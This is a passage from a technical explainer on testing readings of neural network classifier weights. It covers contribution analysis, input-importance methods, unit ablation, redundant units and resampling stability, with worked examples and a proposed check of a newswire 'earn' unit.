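A remedy that takes less compute is to keep the network unchanged and give the output layer different inputs. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from the last hidden layer's activations, usually with many more features than units, and an output layer then uses the features in place of the units. If the dictionary separated fur, wheels and water, each class in the example could have one positive weight, on its own feature. A photograph of a cat on a bus would then give equal logits to "cat" and "bus" and add nothing to the logit for "ship".

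One way to get output weights for the features is to multiply the original output weights by the dictionary. The resulting virtual weights describe the original classifier but include its interference weights. Another way is to fit a new sparse layer to the features, which should remove most of the interference because each weight can change independently. Olah and colleagues expect interference weights to disappear when training adjusts the virtual weights directly, but they add that a small penalty may be necessary because real features are rarely perfectly separate. They also warn that this training can create connections the original network never had. The new layer may therefore be easier to read but less faithful to the original.

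Learned features can be hard to describe even when the layer fitted to them is accurate, as in the AG News experiment by Stammer and colleagues. They can also be polysemantic, as several were in the tiny language model's transcoder. In addition, dictionaries don't reproduce the original activations exactly. The researchers who studied the tiny language model added the missing part back to the logits as a correction, which they couldn't trace to any single weight. In a classifier, a new output layer that receives only the features would lose any evidence the dictionary missed.

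We also don't know how often hidden units need to be replaced with learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary hidden units of language models give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. This weakens the case for assuming a learned dictionary will give a shorter explanation than the original units, though it doesn't show that each unit has a single meaning.

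## How can a reading of the weights be tested?

Suppose someone reads the weights of a newswire classifier and concludes that unit 5 drives the class "earn". If so, changing the activation of unit 5 on real stories should change the probability of "earn". To test a claim like this about one unit, a researcher can measure the unit's contributions, switch it off, or retrain the classifier to see whether a similar unit appears. Keeping only the largest weights, or asking people to guess the classifier's answers, tests a list of units at once.

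### Measuring contributions

The easiest test is to multiply the unit's output weight by its activations on real inputs. Sanger proposed this in 1989 and called it contribution analysis. According to Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, he argued that a unit may contribute little if either its weight or its activation is small, even if the other is large. He tried the method on a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech. He calculated a contribution for every combination of output, hidden unit and input, then looked for patterns that showed how the task was divided among the hidden units.

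For example, a classifier might have three hidden units with positive weights to "earn" and weights of zero to "acq". The table shows averages over the stories on each topic:

| Unit | Weight to "earn" | Activation, earnings stories | Activation, acquisition stories | Contribution, earnings stories | Contribution, acquisition stories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
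| B | 2 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| C | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |

Unit A has the largest weight, but unit B contributes nearly five times as much on earnings stories. Unit C contributes the most, but it adds the same amount on acquisition stories, so it doesn't help to tell the two topics apart. The last column is the best guide to which units do. For any two classes $k$ and $l$, it is

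$$D_j = (w_{kj} - w_{lj})\,(\bar h_j^{\,k} - \bar h_j^{\,l})$$

where $\bar h_j^{\,k}$ is the unit's average activation on inputs of class $k$. Added over all units, $D_j$ shows how much the average gap between the two logits changes from one kind of story to the other, which is 1.26 in the example. Rescaling a unit, reversing it or adding a constant to its column of weights leaves $D_j$ unchanged, so it avoids three of the problems with raw weights. But it is zero for a suppressor with the same average activation in both classes, even if the classifier depends on that suppressor. An average can also hide a unit that is active on one earnings story in a hundred and decides the answer there, so it helps to look at individual stories too.

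Sanger also multiplied each contribution by 1 if the output should be on for that input and by −1 if it should be off. A positive contribution then always pushes the output towards the correct answer. Shultz and Elman also used this version, but found that it seemed to obscure part of the network's solution when the task was to tell apart two interlocking spirals. They also point out that the network does not have access to the correct answer when it represents an input. The plain product is better for testing what drives "earn", because a unit can drive a wrong answer as well as a right one.

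### Data with known answers

Researchers can test a method of reading weights on data they have generated themselves, where they know which variables matter. Ecologists have done this for methods that rank a network's inputs. An earlier comparison of eight such methods used real data, for which nobody knew the true ranking. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) therefore repeated it on simulated data with relationships they had defined.

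Two of the methods start from the same quantity. If $u_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, the product $c_{ij} = u_{ji} v_j$ measures one path from the input to the output. The connection-weight method adds up these products with their signs. Garson's method takes their absolute values, works out each input's share of the total for each hidden unit, and adds up the shares:

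$$C_i = \sum_j c_{ij} \qquad\qquad G_i = \sum_j \frac{|c_{ij}|}{\sum_l |c_{lj}|}$$

The connection-weight method did best, with an average similarity of 0.92 between its rankings and the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's method scored lowest, although ecologists used it more than any other.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe a weakness in Garson's method that may explain this. If an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another, the two effects should partly cancel, but absolute values add them together. The following example has two inputs and two hidden units:

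| Input | Product through first hidden unit | Product through second hidden unit | Connection weight | Garson's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |

If the hidden units are linear, input 1 has no effect on the output, so the connection weight of zero is right and Garson's share is wrong. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that a variable's contribution in a two-layer linear network follows directly from the linear coefficients. With nonlinear hidden units, the two paths may cancel only partly. If one unit responds to small values of input 1 and the other only to large ones, the output could rise and then fall as the input increases, even though the connection weight is still zero.

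Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables to the nonlinear regression function*, reached the opposite conclusion in a later simulation, finding Garson's method preferable to connection weights in every sample. Fischer also criticises the design of most earlier comparisons. The best method seems to depend on the simulated data and on what counts as importance, so a score of 0.92 in one simulation doesn't guarantee a correct ranking elsewhere.

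Kingston and colleagues give an example in which connection weights look badly wrong. They generated a series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus noise, and trained two networks to predict it. One had only the three relevant inputs and no hidden units. The other had 15 inputs and two hidden units:

| | True weight | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
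| 1 step earlier | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 steps earlier | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 steps earlier | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 steps earlier | 0 | not an input | 3.498 |
| 13 steps earlier | 0 | not an input | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

In the larger network, the two largest connection weights belong to inputs that don't matter. Kingston and colleagues conclude that this network learned the wrong relationship, even though the two networks' predictions were almost identical. But if those two inputs had effects of about 3.5, the larger network's predictions would have been far off. More likely, the weights misrepresent what the network computes, perhaps because its hidden units are nonlinear. In either case, an accurate network can have misleading weights.

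All these studies rank inputs, so they don't directly test whether a hidden unit's output weight shows which class it drives. Kingston and colleagues adapted a 2002 proposal by Olden and Jackson into a test that covers hidden units. They shuffle the correct answers, retrain the network many times, and keep a hidden unit only if its importance exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data. In their example, the test removed every hidden unit, which was correct because the true relationship was linear.

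Applying the same idea to a newswire classifier would mean shuffling the topic labels, retraining the network, and measuring how large the $D_j$ for "earn" become by chance. Unit numbers don't correspond across separately trained networks, so the fairest comparison is with the largest value in each network trained on shuffled labels. This test can show that a link is stronger than chance would produce, but not that the unit drives the class.

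### Switching units off

Ablation tests the prediction more directly. For a unit in the last hidden layer, it doesn't even require running the network again. Setting the activation to a fixed value $a$ changes the logit of class $k$ by

$$w_{kj}\,(a - h_j)$$

so stored activations and output weights are enough to calculate the new probabilities.

The result can depend on $a$, the value to which the unit's activation is set. Suppose a unit with a large weight is almost constant, and so acts as a bias. Setting its activation to zero could change most of the answers and wrongly suggest that the unit detects the class, while setting it to its average changes almost nothing.

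Researchers disagree about which value to set a unit's activation to. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, says that setting activations to zero is generally unprincipled unless zero is the unit's default value. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, chose zero because it did less damage in their image networks than using the average. It makes sense to try both values when testing a claim about a single unit.

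Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{max}}$ is the average activation on the class that activates the unit most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.6 on one class and 0.2 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured the loss on test images.

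A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage ablating it did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network trained on MNIST digits and −0.428 in one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could give a misleading picture of a network.

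Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but looked at each class separately. One of their networks was AlexNet, an older image classifier, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class.

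The two sets of results are compatible, because a fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity didn't predict a large drop in overall accuracy when it was removed, but removing more selective units caused a larger drop in the worst-affected class. A reading such as "unit 5 drives 'earn'" is about one class, so the test should measure accuracy on that class as well as overall.

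After a unit is removed, the worst-affected of 365 classes will tend to show a large drop partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random directions, each a mixture of many units, which did less damage to individual classes than removing real units did. Naming the class before the ablation avoids the problem.

It is hard to predict which class will be harmed most by removing a given unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model to do this using only the unit's responses to images. With the best single measure, how well the unit matched labelled concepts such as beds, the model was right 38.67% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

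*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none. The distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicated how important it was, so a reader who looks only at output weights may miss useful evidence. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective units did more damage early in training than later, so an ablation on a half-trained network may give the wrong answer about the finished one.

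A large ablation effect doesn't always mean that a unit has learned something useful. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels did. Ablation can show that the classifier depends on a unit, but not that this dependence will help on new data.

### When several units do the same job

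If removing a unit has no effect, another unit may be able to do its job. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time would lead us to conclude that neither broke it.

The same thing can happen in a classifier. Suppose two units each contribute 5 to the logit of "earn" on some story, and the only other class has a logit of zero:

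| Units switched off | Logit gap | Probability of "earn" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

Each unit supplies half of the logit gap, though neither seems to matter by itself when judged by the probability or the predicted class. Mueller notes that the effects of several causes in a neural network are often additive, so each still makes a measurable difference. In the output layer, effects on the logits are exactly additive, but softmax hides this. An ablation test should therefore record logit gaps as well as probabilities and accuracy.

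Mueller suggests two other remedies, one of which is to remove units in groups. A layer with 2,048 units has about 2.1 million pairs, and far too many larger groups to test them all, so Mueller recommends a greedy search as a compromise. Zhou and colleagues had done this by repeatedly removing whichever unit most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

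The other remedy is to activate a unit on inputs where it is normally inactive. In the example, the probability of "earn" is 0.5 when both units are off, and turning on either one raises it to 0.993. Each unit is therefore enough to produce the answer, which switching off one at a time did not reveal. The artificial activation should stay within the range that real stories produce, because the classifier's behaviour outside that range may never matter.

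Training methods can create this kind of redundancy. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to a convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on any one class much less, because the information about each class had spread across more units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that redundancy may explain why ablation studies of class-selective units disagree. It cites work in which removing single units suggested that selectivity didn't help, while removing many units suggested that it did.

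In some networks, a second component takes over only when the first is missing, as with the "backup heads" in language models that Mueller cites. Units in the last hidden layer can't do this for each other, because they aren't connected to each other and feed only into the output layer. But if a researcher removes a unit from an earlier layer, later units may compensate.

### Does the same result appear again?

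A link between a unit and a class might also be an accident of the training data. To check this, a researcher can resample the training data and refit the output layer, keeping the hidden units fixed. The Jaccard index is a standard way to compare the resulting lists of units. It is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 units share 15, the index is 15/25, or 0.6.

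Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used this index to study circuits in three language models. They kept each model fixed, resampled the test sentences 100 times and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between circuits was only 0.561, compared with 0.799 when they paraphrased the sentences instead. Changing the search settings could matter even more. In one case, a circuit's overlap with the median circuit was 0.086.

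They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For lists of 20 units, two lists would have to share about 18 on average. These circuits come from approximate searches through a whole model, so output layers may be more stable. But the lists could look unstable for a harmless reason if an L1 penalty picks a different near-duplicate unit in each sample. Grouping near-duplicates before comparing the lists would reduce this problem.

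Méloux and colleagues also found that the effect of a single connection varied between inputs, even when they measured it exactly. In the small language model GPT-2, the standard deviation of the effect across inputs was often about half its average. The same could be true of a hidden unit, so a report of its average effect on "earn" should include the spread across stories.

Retraining the network from a different random start is a harder test. Shultz and Elman trained three networks on each of several small problems. The networks for a given problem often had different numbers of hidden units, and the units had different roles, but all three networks separated the inputs in similar ways. A precise claim about unit 5 might therefore be true of one network even if another network has no similar unit.

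Some relationships between units and classes carry over to new copies of a network. Zhou and colleagues built a model to predict which class is harmed most when a unit is removed. They fitted it to units from three copies of AlexNet, and it reached 38.67% accuracy on two other copies with different random starts. So what a unit responds to helps predict which class needs it, even in a network the model wasn't fitted to.

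If a link between a hidden unit and a class disappears when the output layer is refitted to new samples, the original weight may have been due to chance. If the link disappears only when the whole network is retrained, it may still describe the original classifier correctly, but it isn't a general fact about how such networks classify news. Neither test rules out that the unit is a suppressor.

### A proposed check of the "earn" reading

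Ayinde and Zurada's Reuters network is small enough for all these tests, with five units in its last hidden layer and ten topics. They read unit 5 as the strongest unit for "earn". The check proposed below, which they did not run, should use stories the network hasn't seen in training, and the researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect would count.

| What to compute | Result that would count against the reading |
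|---|---|
| $D_5$ for "earn" against each of the other nine topics | It is close to zero or negative for most of them |
| The change in logit gaps, probabilities and accuracy on each topic when unit 5 is fixed at its average | Earnings stories change little, or no more than stories on other topics |
| The same changes for all 31 possible groups of one to five units | Adding unit 5 to a group makes almost no difference, whichever group it is |
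| The probability of "earn" on other stories when unit 5 is raised to its average on earnings stories | It doesn't rise, or another topic gains more |
| $D_5$ after refitting the output layer to 100 resamples of the training stories | It often changes sign or falls behind most other units |

The researcher could also retrain the whole network from, say, 20 random starts and match the new units to the original ones by how closely their activations agree on the same stories. If most of the new networks had no unit like unit 5, the reading would apply only to the original network.

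The comparison between "earn" and "acq" matters most, because units 5 and 3 are the strongest for both topics in the published reading. Suppose unit 5 has a weight of 4 to both topics and an activation of 0.9 on some story, and the logits are 4.9 for "earn", 4.7 for "acq" and zero for the other eight topics. Setting unit 5 to zero would lower the probability of "earn" from 0.53 to 0.25 and that of "acq" from 0.44 to 0.20, which is exactly the same proportion. A researcher who checked only "earn" might conclude that unit 5 drives that topic. If the real network behaved like this, a better reading would be that unit 5 separates company news from everything else, and the researcher would have to examine the other units to find what separates earnings from acquisitions.
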